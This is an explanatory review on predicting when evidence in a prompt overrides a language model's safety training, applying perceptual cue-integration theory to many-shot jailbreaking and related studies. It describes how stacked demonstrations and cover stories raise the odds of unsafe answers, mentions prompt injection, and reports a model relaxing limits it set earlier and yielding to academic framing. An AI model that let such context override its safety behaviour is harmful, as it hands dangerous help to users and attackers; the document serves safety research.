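# Predicting when in-context evidence overrides a model's safety training

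## What does it mean for context to override safety training?

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents write by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Before releasing a model, developers train it not to do certain things, such as explaining how to build a weapon. This safety training mostly works on ordinary requests. But the model also responds to everything else in its prompt, and enough material of the right kind can bring back the unwanted behaviour without changing the model itself.

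A *trained disposition* is a tendency that training puts into the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Refusing harmful requests is the standard example. *In-context evidence* is anything in the prompt that makes a different behaviour more likely, whether examples, facts, instructions or framing. An *override* happens when the behaviour suggested by the context becomes more likely than the trained one.

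### How training leaves a model with dispositions

Most developers publish little about how they train their models, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, documents every stage of training for an open model family. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Two shorter stages follow, one on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and similar material, and the other on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues a text in whatever manner the text suggests.

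Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the usual steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict good responses to prompts, using the same next-token objective as base training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the contrast between a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scorer grades them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. The scorer can be a learned model of human preferences or, for tasks with checkable answers, a fixed rule. For the larger Olmo 3 model, post-training took about nine days of computing, compared with about 47 for the base stages.

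Each training stage changes the probabilities of a model's responses without installing a rule. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at successive stages with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, which fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The rate rose again with DPO, and was 3.9% in the finished model. A variant trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning on general tasks gave unsafe answers to 55.7%, more than the base model itself. The versions differ in their data as well as their methods, so one can infer little about a stage's effect on safety from its name.

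Latif and colleagues describe the model as a distribution over responses given a request and a system context. A disposition should be thought of in the same way, as a probability conditional on a prompt. The same weights can give quite different probabilities under different prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation), and to 99.53% on the company's own website, which uses one.

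A model that refuses a request once may not refuse it every time, even when the prompt stays the same. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, twenty times each. He varied only the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how freely a model departs from its most probable tokens. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got different verdicts on different runs. The strength of the disposition to refuse also depended on the subject. Verdicts were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text and the most stable for requests about self-harm, though there were only 15 of the latter.

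### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is learning from the information in the prompt alone, with no change to the weights. Show a model a few sentences with their translations, then a new sentence, and it will translate the new one. Each such example is a *shot*. A many-shot prompt holds dozens or hundreds of them, and nothing restricts the examples to useful tasks. They can just as well show an assistant answering requests that a safe assistant would decline. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) described the result on models of that period: a handful of such exchanges still ended in a refusal, while a prompt with up to 256 could override the training. ("Jailbreak" is the common word for any input that gets a model past its safety training.)

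Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without changing the prompt, by using a steering vector. A steering vector is a direction in the space of the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model runs shifts its behaviour towards or away from a trait such as refusal.

### Log-odds and negative log-likelihood

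Percentages are a poor scale here because the interesting changes often happen very close to 0%. The usual alternative is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1−p), where p is the probability of the behaviour. A probability of 0.02 gives odds of 1 to 49 and log-odds of about −3.9. A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, and 0.98 gives about +3.9.

A related measure, negative log-likelihood (NLL), is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives a particular response, so a lower NLL means a more likely response. For example, a response with a probability of 0.02 has an NLL of 3.9.

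| Probability | Odds | Log-odds | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 to 9,999 | −9.2 | 9.2 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | −4.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.02 | 1 to 49 | −3.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.98 | 49 to 1 | +3.9 | 0.02 |

Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer once in 10,000 tries, and some added context raises that to once in 100. The log-odds of an unsafe answer rise from −9.2 to −4.6, which is halfway to even chances, so a second piece of evidence as strong as the first would raise the rate to about 50%. The first change looks small in whole percentages because the rate only goes from 0% to 1%.

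Anthropic's two figures look different on this scale as well. The harmful rates are 5.33% and 0.47%, less than five points apart, but the log-odds are −2.9 and −5.4, which means the system prompt cut the odds of a harmful response roughly twelvefold. The same five points in the middle of the scale, from 50% to 55%, would be worth only 0.2. (These rates are averages over many kinds of request, so neither number describes any single one.)

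Log-odds have a further attraction, which is that evidence adds up on them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, takes this form:

log-odds after the evidence = prior log-odds + ln(Bayes factor)

The prior log-odds, written *b*, are the log-odds of the behaviour before any in-context evidence. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis, such as "this assistant answers such requests", than under its rival, such as "this assistant refuses them". Adding the logarithm of the Bayes factor to *b* gives the log-odds after the evidence. If the behaviour starts at a probability of 0.02, a Bayes factor of 49 raises it to 0.5, and another 49 raises it to 0.98. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) base their account of prompting and steering on this sum in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*.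 The sum gives "enough context" a precise meaning, though whether a language model behaves like a Bayesian reasoner is an empirical question.

### Three ways to measure an override

The direct method is to run the prompt many times, classify each response as safe or unsafe, and report the rate of unsafe responses. This comes closest to measuring what people care about, but it easily misses rare behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a single output either shows the behaviour or doesn't, while a prompt's probability of producing it is continuous, and often below 1% without being zero. Fifty samples from a prompt with a 1% chance will contain no unsafe answer about 60% of the time, and fifty samples would barely distinguish that prompt from one with a 0.01% chance.

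Sampling also needs a judge, usually another language model, and the results depend heavily on which one is used. When Latif and colleagues used one judge on SORRY-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 and a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had similar rates of unsafe responses, at 5.5% and 5.7%. Under the benchmark's own judge, which applies a different standard, the rates were 23.2% and 13.1%. It is also unclear how to count missing answers. About a fifth of GPT-5.5's entries on that benchmark had no text to judge, because the output was empty or the provider had blocked it, and these were counted as safe. Two contexts can still be compared under one judge and one set of conventions, but a statement like "the model complies 20% of the time" is incomplete unless it specifies both.

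The second method skips sampling. The experimenter takes an unsafe answer written in advance and reads off the probability the model gives it. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, did this in 2024, averaging over many pairs of a target question *q*\* and a harmful answer *a*\*, each preceded by *n* demonstrations:

NLL = average of −log P(*a*\* | *q*₁, *a*₁, …, *qₙ*, *aₙ*, *q*\*)

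Anil and colleagues chose the measure because it detects changes even while successful attacks are still very rare. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider gives, so they had to leave out Google DeepMind's models at the time.

Jones and colleagues note that the NLL of a given answer doesn't count reworded answers with identical content. The problem is worse for long answers. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has an NLL of 10.5 and a total probability of about 1 in 38,000, even though a model that gives each token such a high probability is plainly likely to comply. So no particular NLL value for a single long answer marks an override. The NLL can also fall without the model becoming more likely to comply. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) reports that some models readily copy the format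 of the demonstrations without complying with the request, and others comply without copying the format. A model of the first kind would assign a higher probability to the opening of an unsafe answer in that format and still refuse.

Another measure is forced choice, in which the model can answer only "Yes" or "No". Bigelow and colleagues used sets of 1,000 questions, each asking whether a statement is something the model would say. "Yes" fits the unwanted personality in half of the questions and "No" fits it in the other half, so a model that tends to agree doesn't score higher for it. The log-odds come directly from the probabilities of the two tokens, without a judge or sampling error, and are zero at the crossover, where the two answers are equally likely. These properties make the data well suited to fitting curves.

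The Yes/No comparison is also the measure furthest from real use. It ignores the probability of any third reply, such as declining to answer, and a model that says "Yes" to an unpleasant statement about itself hasn't done anything harmful by saying so. Jones and colleagues, who used two-option questions for part of their own work, caution that such answers might not reflect what a model does with open-ended prompts. Predicting the Yes/No crossover well is real evidence for a formula, but it doesn't yet show that the formula can predict when a model will write out something dangerous.

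### The question of prediction

The aim is to predict whether the evidence in a given context will override a model's trained disposition. A useful prediction would estimate how much more context is needed to bring the log-odds of an unsafe answer to zero, using a few quick measurements made with little or no context. Tracking the rate of unsafe answers isn't enough, because equal increases in log-odds barely change the rate near 0% but change it sharply around 50%. Bigelow and colleagues think the transition points matter for safety for this reason, since behaviour might change suddenly once the context passes some threshold.

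Points below the crossover are also worth forecasting, because someone who can ask repeatedly does not need even chances. A prompt with a 0.1% chance of an unsafe answer has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 1,000 independent tries. For a developer with millions of users, the climb from −9 to −5 may matter more than the crossover itself.

At the start of 2023, a typical context window, the most text a model can take in at once, was about 4,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long essay. About a year later, Anil and colleagues could cite one of 10 million tokens. The smaller windows had been an accidental safeguard because they limited how many demonstrations a prompt could contain.

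The text in a model's context no longer comes only from the user. An agent that browses the web or works through a code repository also reads material written by strangers, some of whom may have written it to redirect the agent, a technique known as prompt injection. Ordinary long conversations raise a milder version of the same problem. Reviewers at Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation. It also seemed somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate, such as presenting it as an academic exercise.

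Context has little effect on some models and can make others less compliant. *CyberDualEval* (2026) added realistic statements of purpose before 50 cybersecurity tasks. The statements hardly changed the behaviour of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and a DeepSeek model. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but it complied less often with legitimate ones. Its rate of correct compliance fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending on the wording.

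## How does reliability-weighted cue integration work?

Anyone who picks up a cup has two estimates of its width, one from sight and one from the grip of finger and thumb, and the two rarely agree exactly. Psychologists call each source of evidence a *cue*, and a cue's *reliability* is how precise or diagnostic it is. Their main theory of how people combine cues is that people weight each one in proportion to its reliability. Experimenters have been testing the theory's numerical predictions on people for more than twenty years. The same mathematics gives a formula for when context should override a trained disposition.

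### Combining two noisy measurements

Suppose two instruments measure the same length. Each is right on average, but its readings scatter around the truth in a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance σ², and the errors of one have nothing to do with the errors of the other. Reliability is then 1/σ². A weighted average of the two readings is

x̂ = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

and its own variance is w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂². The best weight is the one that makes this variance as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wσ₁² = (1 − w)σ₂², and therefore

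w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

So each weight is proportional to 1/variance. Putting w back into the expression for the variance shows that the reliabilities add: 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

If one reading is 10 with variance 1 and another is 16 with variance 2, their reliabilities are 1 and 0.5. The weights are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, and the combined estimate is 10 × 2/3 + 16 × 1/3 = 12. Its reliability is 1.5, so its variance is 2/3, lower than that of either reading.

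*Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration* (Landy, Banks and Knill, 2011) lists the conditions for this result. The cues must be right on average, Gaussian, independent and measuring the same thing. If their errors are correlated, the weights must account for the correlation. For example, two thermometers in the same draught give less information than two in different places, because the draught affects both readings.

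### Sight, touch and sound

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested the rule on sight and touch. Four observers judged the height of a simulated ridge, about 55 millimetres tall. They saw it as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it through one motorised device for the index finger and another for the thumb. To make sight less reliable, Ernst and Banks scattered the dots randomly in depth, at four levels of noise including none.

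Observers judged the height of ridges by sight alone, by touch alone, and with both senses together. In the single-sense trials, they compared two ridges and chose the taller. This gave a threshold for each sense, defined as the height difference at which observers chose correctly 84% of the time. The threshold for touch was about 8.5% of the ridge's height. For sight, it rose from 4% with clean dots to 20% with the noisiest. Since variance is proportional to the square of the threshold, these results predict that when both senses are available, sight should get a weight of about 0.82 with clean dots and about 0.15 with the noisiest.

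In the two-sense trials, the observers compared a ridge whose seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 millimetres with one whose heights agreed. None of them noticed the conflicts. If a ridge that looks 58 millimetres tall and feels 52 seems equal to a consistent ridge of 57, then sight has a weight of 5/6. The measured weight of sight fell as visual noise increased, much as predicted, and the thresholds for both senses together were also close to the predicted values. The noise level changed at random between trials and each ridge lasted one second, so the observers must have adjusted their weights within each trial.

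Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, ran a similar experiment with clicks and blurred blobs of light. Blurring raised the error in locating a blob from about 1 degree to about 20, while the error for a click was about 6. When the blobs were sharp, people located the combined event mostly by the light, just as a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet. When the blobs were very blurred, people relied mostly on the sound. Alais and Burr predicted these shifts from measurements of each sense alone, with no free parameters.

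They also checked precision, which is a stricter test. Someone who relied on sight in half the trials and hearing in the other half would give intermediate answers on average without becoming more precise. Across six observers, having both cues improved precision over the single-sense average by a factor of 1.425. The rule predicts 1.414, the square root of 2, when the two cues are equally reliable.

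Not every experiment matched the rule. Alais and Burr discuss an earlier study in which vision had more weight than the rule predicts, and Landy and colleagues cite others with suboptimal weights. The groups of participants were also small. Still, the basic pattern, in which a cue loses influence as it gets noisier, has appeared across many combinations of senses and visual cues.

Based on such results, Knill and Pouget (2004) hypothesized in *The Bayesian brain* that the brain represents sensory information as probability distributions, so that an estimate comes with its own uncertainty. They described growing evidence that perception is "Bayes' optimal", a weaker claim than it sounds. They point out that people often perform well below what the stimulus would allow, and the real question is whether people take uncertainty into account at each stage of processing.

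The brain also doesn't need to calculate a variance to weight cues by their reliability. Ernst and Banks sketch a mechanism with two groups of neurons, one for vision and one for touch, in which each neuron responds most strongly to a certain height and the brain multiplies the two groups' patterns of activity. Noise in the picture spreads out the visual pattern, which moves the peak of the product towards the height indicated by touch. A language model could likewise weight evidence by its reliability without representing that reliability as a number.

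### Choosing between two answers

A model either complies with a request or refuses it, so the version of the theory that matters most here is the one for two rival hypotheses, H and H′. Landy and colleagues give the general form. If the cues *d*₁ to *dₙ* are independent once the true hypothesis is given, then

P(H | d₁, …, dₙ) ∝ P(H) · P(d₁ | H) · … · P(dₙ | H)

and the same holds for H′. Dividing one expression by the other removes the unknown constant and leaves a product of ratios. The first ratio is the prior odds, and each of the others is the Bayes factor of one cue. Taking logarithms gives the familiar sum, now with one term for each cue:

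log-odds after all cues = b + ln BF₁ + ln BF₂ + … + ln BFₙ

A cue's reliability determines the size of its contribution, so this formula has no separate term for reliability. A witness who is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, has a Bayes factor of 9 and adds 2.2 to the log-odds, while one who is right 60% of the time has a Bayes factor of 1.5 and adds 0.4.

As in the Gaussian rule, a noisier cue counts for less. Suppose a cue averages +1 when H is true and −1 when H′ is true, with variance σ² in both cases. A reading of *x* then adds 2*x*/σ² to the log-odds, so doubling the variance halves the contribution. But the Gaussian rule averages two readings, so the result always lies between them, whereas two cues that both favour H push the log-odds further than either would alone.

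Real observers may count a cue for more or less than it is worth. An *integration weight* in front of each term allows for this:

log-odds = b + w₁ ln BF₁ + w₂ ln BF₂ + …

A weight of 1 means the observer counts the cue correctly. A lower weight means under-counting, and a higher weight means over-counting. Unlike the weights in the average, these need not add up to 1. *Automatic multisensory integration follows subjective confidence rather than objective performance* (Gao, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason people might miscount. How much an irrelevant cue affected participants' judgments depended on how confident they felt about it, rather than how accurate they were with it.

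Integration weights are hard to measure because an experimenter can infer only the product of the weight and the log Bayes factor from behaviour. The 90% witness at a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.1, the same as a 75% witness at full weight. To separate the weight from the log Bayes factor, the experimenter needs to know the cue's reliability independently, as Ernst and Banks did from their single-sense thresholds.

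### When cues disagree too much

The earlier readings of 10 and 16 had variances of 1 and 2, so a gap of 6 or more would arise by chance only about once in 1,900 pairs of measurements. A sensible person would suspect that the two instruments were measuring different things. The averaging rule still gives 12 with a variance of 2/3, the same variance as if the readings had been identical.

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, built that suspicion into the theory. Their ideal observer considers two possibilities, that a flash and a sound have one cause or that they have two. It works out the probability p₁ of a common cause from how far apart the flash and the sound seem to be, and from how often such pairs belong together in general. The estimate of where the sound came from is then a mixture:

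estimate = p₁ × (estimate if one cause) + (1 − p₁) × (estimate if two causes)

If the cues have one cause, the observer combines them, weighting each by its reliability. If they have two, the observer ignores the flash when locating the sound. No fixed set of weights can describe the result, because p₁ depends on the gap between the cues.

Nineteen people reported where they saw a brief flash and where they heard a brief noise. Each trial presented the flash, the noise or both, at any of five positions spanning 20 degrees. The model, with four fitted parameters, explained 97% of the variance in 250 data points, compared with 56% for a model that always combines the cues. Parameters fitted to half the data did almost as well on the other half, so the good fit wasn't due to overfitting.

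The table illustrates the curve this produces, using the average parameters from the individual fits. The sound seems to come from straight ahead, and the flash appears at increasing distances to one side. The 30-degree distance is beyond the range of the experiment.

| Distance of the flash | Probability of a common cause | Pull on the sound | Pull if cues always combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 36% | 1.6° | 4.6° |
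| 10° | 27% | 2.5° | 9.2° |
| 20° | 7% | 1.3° | 18.4° |
| 30° | 0.5% | 0.1° | 27.7° |

With causal inference, the flash's pull on the sound's perceived location grows as the two move apart, then peaks and fades. If people always combined the cues, the pull would keep growing with distance. The shift from combining the cues to separating them is gradual because the observer is rarely certain whether they share a cause. The review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* reports the same gradual transition in other behavioural studies, with partial integration at intermediate distances.

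For a choice between two answers, the equivalent of a second cause is that the evidence may be irrelevant to the question. A jury that begins to suspect a witness of reciting a script will give little weight to further statements and may discount the earlier ones. Under plain addition, a steady supply of evidence for a behaviour raises its probability along an S-shaped curve towards 100%. Under causal inference, the curve could flatten before it reaches 50%, or rise and then fall back towards the prior, because more evidence can strengthen a case but may also make it look contrived.

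### The trained disposition as a prior

When applied to a language model, the theory treats the trained disposition as the prior and the parts of the context as cues. A model that complies with some kind of harmful request once in 400 tries has prior log-odds of about −6. Suppose a set of examples adds 2 to the log-odds and a cover story adds 3. The examples alone would raise the compliance rate to 1.8%, and the story alone would raise it to 4.7%. Together they would bring the log-odds to −1, a rate of 27%, and one more unit of evidence would bring the rate to the 50% crossover.

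One term comes from training and the others from the prompt, but this makes little mathematical difference. In the Gaussian case, as Landy and colleagues show, a prior enters the average as one more cue with its own variance. A more important difference is that a ridge has a true height, whereas no fact about the world settles whether a model will comply. The hypotheses must therefore be about something else, such as what sort of assistant is writing the text, and the theory doesn't specify what.

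Isolating a cue is also harder. Ernst and Banks could turn off the picture and leave only touch, but no prompt removes what training has put into the weights. Researchers can therefore measure a cue's contribution only by comparing results with and without it, and the baseline prompt may contain other, unnoticed cues. Landy and colleagues describe how unnoticed cues misled research on depth perception. People relied less on the difference between their two eyes' views when a ridge was on a computer screen than when it was a real object, probably because the focus of their eyes was evidence that the screen was flat. A prompt's length, layout or system message could have a similar effect on a model.

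Independence is the most doubtful assumption. A hundred examples written by the same person in the same style can share the same errors, like thermometers in one draught, so an observer who treated them as a hundred separate pieces of evidence would overcount. If each additional example contributes less than the last, that is evidence against only the simplest form of the theory, which assumes independence.

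### What would count as a test

Four kinds of result would bear on whether a model weights evidence in this way:

- **Joint behaviour.** The experimenter measures the log-odds with no added context and with each cue alone, then predicts the behaviour under both cues without adjusting anything.
- **Additivity across the range.** A given cue should move the log-odds by the same amount whatever else is in the context. Plotted against the number of examples, the log-odds with and without a cover story should form parallel lines.
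- **Sensitivity to reliability.** If the experimenter leaves a cue's content alone and makes its source less trustworthy, its contribution should shrink, and by a predictable amount. Going from a source that is right 90% of the time to one that is right 60% of the time should cut the contribution from 2.2 to 0.4.
- **The effect of conflict.** If the model performs causal inference, a context that departs too far from what is plausible should lose influence.

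The example of the cover story shows how sharply a joint prediction can separate rival rules:

| Rule for combining the two cues | Predicted rate of compliance |
|---|---|
| Log-odds add | 27% |
| Increases in the rate add | 6.3% |
| Only the stronger cue counts | 4.7% |
| The log-odds average | 2.9% |

Perception experiments seldom offer such clear contrasts. Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, compared fourteen ways of combining cues and found that quite different rules often predict nearly the same gain in sensitivity. Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, adds that many of the alternatives could be called optimal by some criterion. With language models, an experimenter can start from a very low rate of compliance, where the rules make different predictions, but telling them apart there requires a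 measurement that can detect rare behaviour.

The simple theory must pass the joint prediction and additivity tests, but so will any formula that adds fixed contributions on the log-odds scale, even if those contributions reflect how often a phrase occurred in training and have nothing to do with reliability. Only the reliability test checks whether cues are weighted by their reliability. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, describe a demanding version called Bayesian transfer, which tests whether an observer who has learned the prior and the cues in some settings immediately handles a new combination correctly.

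An S-shaped dose-response curve is much weaker evidence. Ernst and Banks's observers produced S-shaped curves even when they used only one sense and had nothing to integrate. In a forced choice between "Yes" and "No", a language model computes a score for each token, and the log-odds are the difference between the two scores. If that difference grows roughly linearly with the number of examples, for whatever reason, the probability will follow an S-shaped curve. A curve with an adjustable midpoint and slope will fit it well, but we can't tell from the fitted slope whether the model gives full weight to weak evidence or half weight to strong evidence.

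A curve that fits the data closely can also be far off at the low rates that matter for safety. Adding log-odds gives a logistic curve, while Ernst and Banks fitted a cumulative Gaussian to their data. The two curves can be scaled to stay within one percentage point of each other everywhere. But four standard deviations below the midpoint, the logistic curve gives a rate of about 1 in 900 and the Gaussian about 1 in 32,000.

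## Do language models weigh conflicting evidence by its reliability?

When two sources conflict, most models shift towards the more reliable one, but seldom by the right amount. Some can identify the more reliable source almost perfectly and still ignore reliability when they answer. The experiments used photographs, estimates of length and distance, and questions of fact, and none of the direct tests measured safety behaviour.

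### Text against images

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) ran the closest equivalent of the sight-and-touch experiments, reported in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*. They gave four small open-weight models 2,765 questions, each with an image that supports one answer and a short passage that supports another. For example, a question might ask the colour of the sky, which is blue in the photograph and grey in the passage. They blurred the image at six levels and replaced the passage's words with random ones at six levels, from none to all, which gave 36 combinations per question.

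For each combination they measured the log-odds of the passage's answer against the image's answer. They took the same measurement with the question alone, with only the passage, and with only the image. The question alone gives the prior log-odds, *b*. Subtracting *b* from each single-source measurement gives the log Bayes factor of that source, *e*, which is positive if it favours the passage's answer. The prediction for both sources together is then

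log-odds = b + w(text) · e(text) + w(image) · e(image)

Blur works by reducing *e*(image), which the experimenters measured separately at each blur level. The two integration weights stay the same for a given model and set of questions.

Barua and colleagues fitted the two weights on the 11 combinations with at most one degraded source. They then predicted the 25 combinations with two degraded sources, on held-out questions. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the log-odds that each rule explains.

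| Model | Follow the surer source | Add both, weights of 1 | Add both, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

These models combine the two sources, and simple addition describes the result well. Adding a term that let the image change the weight of the text raised R² by at most 0.001. A random forest, which can pick up almost any interaction, gained at most 0.015 when the researchers fitted both methods on all 36 combinations. If the models discounted a source more as the conflict grew, as in causal inference, these methods should have detected it. They would have missed a constant discount, because every question contained a conflict and the fitted weights would absorb the discount.

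The fitted weights were all below 1, ranging from 0.43 to 0.86 for text and from 0.59 to 0.93 for images. On the photographs of real-world scenes, an average clean passage added 4.8 to Qwen3.5's log-odds and an average clean image subtracted 1.7. With a prior of −0.1 and weights of 1, the log-odds would be 3.0, a 95% chance that the model gives the passage's answer. With the fitted weights of 0.48 for text and 0.71 for images, they are 1.0, a 73% chance. Noise in the single-source measurements may explain part of this gap, because it tends to flatten a fitted slope. When the researchers fitted averages over many questions instead, most weights moved closer to 1, but the text weights of Qwen3.5 and GLM stayed between 0.55 and 0.74.

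Earlier studies had described vision-language models as having "blind faith in text". Barua and colleagues found instead that the undamaged passages provided 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the images, because a passage states its answer outright. Qwen3.5 and GLM gave images more weight than text on every set of questions, yet Qwen3.5 still favoured the text on two of the three. How often a model sides with a source is therefore weak evidence of how heavily it weights that source, and the same caution applies to a prompt that often overcomes a refusal.

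The weights also carried over to new kinds of damage. The researchers blacked out pixels instead of blurring them, and rewrote the passages to be vaguer instead of scrambling them. They measured each source alone again, then used the old weights to predict the joint answers. The R² was within 0.021 of the R² from newly fitted weights. Three larger models, of 7 to 12 billion parameters, gave similar results.

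The experiment provides less evidence about priors, because Barua and colleagues did not manipulate them. When they fitted a separate weight for the prior, it was near 1 for three models but between 0.53 and 0.66 for Qwen3.5. If refusal behaved the same way, a weight of 0.6 would turn prior log-odds of −6 into −3.6 as soon as any evidence arrived, a shift equivalent to a Bayes factor of 11.

The log-odds measure also needs care. Gemma3 initially gave the two candidate answers almost no probability, partly because it tends to begin with a capital letter. In a check on 90 questions, starting its reply with "The answer is" raised the two answers' typical combined probability from about 3 in 100 million to 0.6. For all four models, in only 75% to 82% of cases did the sign of the log-odds match the answer the model chose after reasoning.

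### Estimating positions and distances

Barua and colleagues measured how much evidence a blurred image gave the model, so their formula can't show whether the model gave the image the right weight. Testing this requires a question with a true numerical answer, so the experimenter can work out each source's reliability from the model's errors.

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested nine models on four such tasks. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lines' lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks came as text, a picture, or both.

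Ma and colleagues' Bayesian Consistency Score measures whether a model changes its reliance on its prior in the right direction. An ideal observer relies more on its prior when the current stimulus is noisier or when it has seen more past examples. The researchers made five changes that should each increase this reliance, such as blurring the picture or lengthening the history of earlier trials. For each change, a model gained a point if it moved the right way, lost one if it moved the wrong way, and got none if it almost ignored the stimulus. Across three tasks, the score could range from −15 to 15. All nine models had positive totals, from 0.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 11.9 for GPT-5 Mini.

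A model can score high and still combine sources badly, because the score ignores the size of each adjustment. In the winding-path task, GPT-5 Mini's error was 0.01 from text alone and 0.2 from pictures alone, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of 1. By the reliability rule, the picture should get a weight of about 1/400. Yet when GPT-5 Mini had both, the picture still affected its answers. Llama 4 Maverick did better than the best weighted average of its separate estimates, so it was probably combining the two non-linearly.

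*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured how much six open-weight models adjust the weight they give each source as its reliability changes. An image showed a marker on a ruled line, with six levels of blur and noise. A sentence gave the marker's position either exactly or as a range covering up to half the line, and the two sources often disagreed by 5% or 10% of the line's length. Every model gave the image more weight when it should have, but the increase was only 11% to 82% of an ideal observer's. The size of that shortfall depends partly on the choice of ideal observer. This one treats every position within the stated range as equally likely. Against a simpler one that treats the sentence as a Gaussian cue, two of the models reached 99%.

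The averages also hid frequent copying. Between 39% and 78% of the answers, depending on the model, were exactly the midpoint of the stated range. A weight of 0.3 on the image could therefore mean that the model copied the sentence most of the time and read the image the rest of the time. Alais and Burr designed their precision check to catch this kind of switching in people. A compliance rate averaged over many requests is ambiguous in the same way, because it can rise smoothly even if the model switches abruptly from refusing to complying on each request.

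Xie and Alanwar also tested two robot-control models that act on camera images and a written instruction. In one set of tasks, only the instruction specified what to do. In another, the arrangement of objects was enough to identify the task. When the researchers swapped in a conflicting instruction, OpenVLA-OFT carried it out in 97% of trials in the first set and at most 1% in the second, although the instructions were equally clear. The other model, π0.5, carried out the conflicting instruction in 28% of trials in the second set.

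These results suggest that a cue's weight depends on whether the model needed it during training, as well as on its reliability. The researchers tried to confirm this by marking every training image with a coloured square that identified the task. The model never learned to use the square, probably because it could already follow the instructions.

### The prompt against stored knowledge

Conflicts between a prompt and a remembered fact are closer to an override, because one side of the conflict is in the model's weights. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, each paired with a one-sentence false statement, such as the wrong director for a film. When the statement simply came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had first given their own answer,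 the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

Better-known facts were harder to override in this second condition, as expected if models have stronger priors about them. Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a subject appeared in a model's training data. A hundredfold increase in page views lowered the log-odds of following the false statement by 1.7 to 2.3, depending on the model. Llama 4 Maverick followed it for 85% of the obscure subjects and 54% of the famous ones.

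Without the earlier commitment, fame made little visible difference for four of the five models. But those models followed the statement almost every time, and at rates that close to 100%, even a two-point fall from 99% to 97% is a change of 1.1 in log-odds.

The wording of the task had a larger effect. Models followed the document nearly 100% of the time when told to use only the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. That instruction changes which source is relevant to the question without adding evidence about, for example, who directed a film. *Task Matters* (2025) found that less plausible passages also had less influence when the task called for the model's own knowledge.

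Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, varied both the model's confidence and the stated reliability of the evidence. They used models that are now old, including Gemma 3 and GPT-4o. Each model chose between two latitudes for a city, and then learned what another model had answered and how accurate that adviser was, from 50% to 100%. (The adviser was fictitious.)

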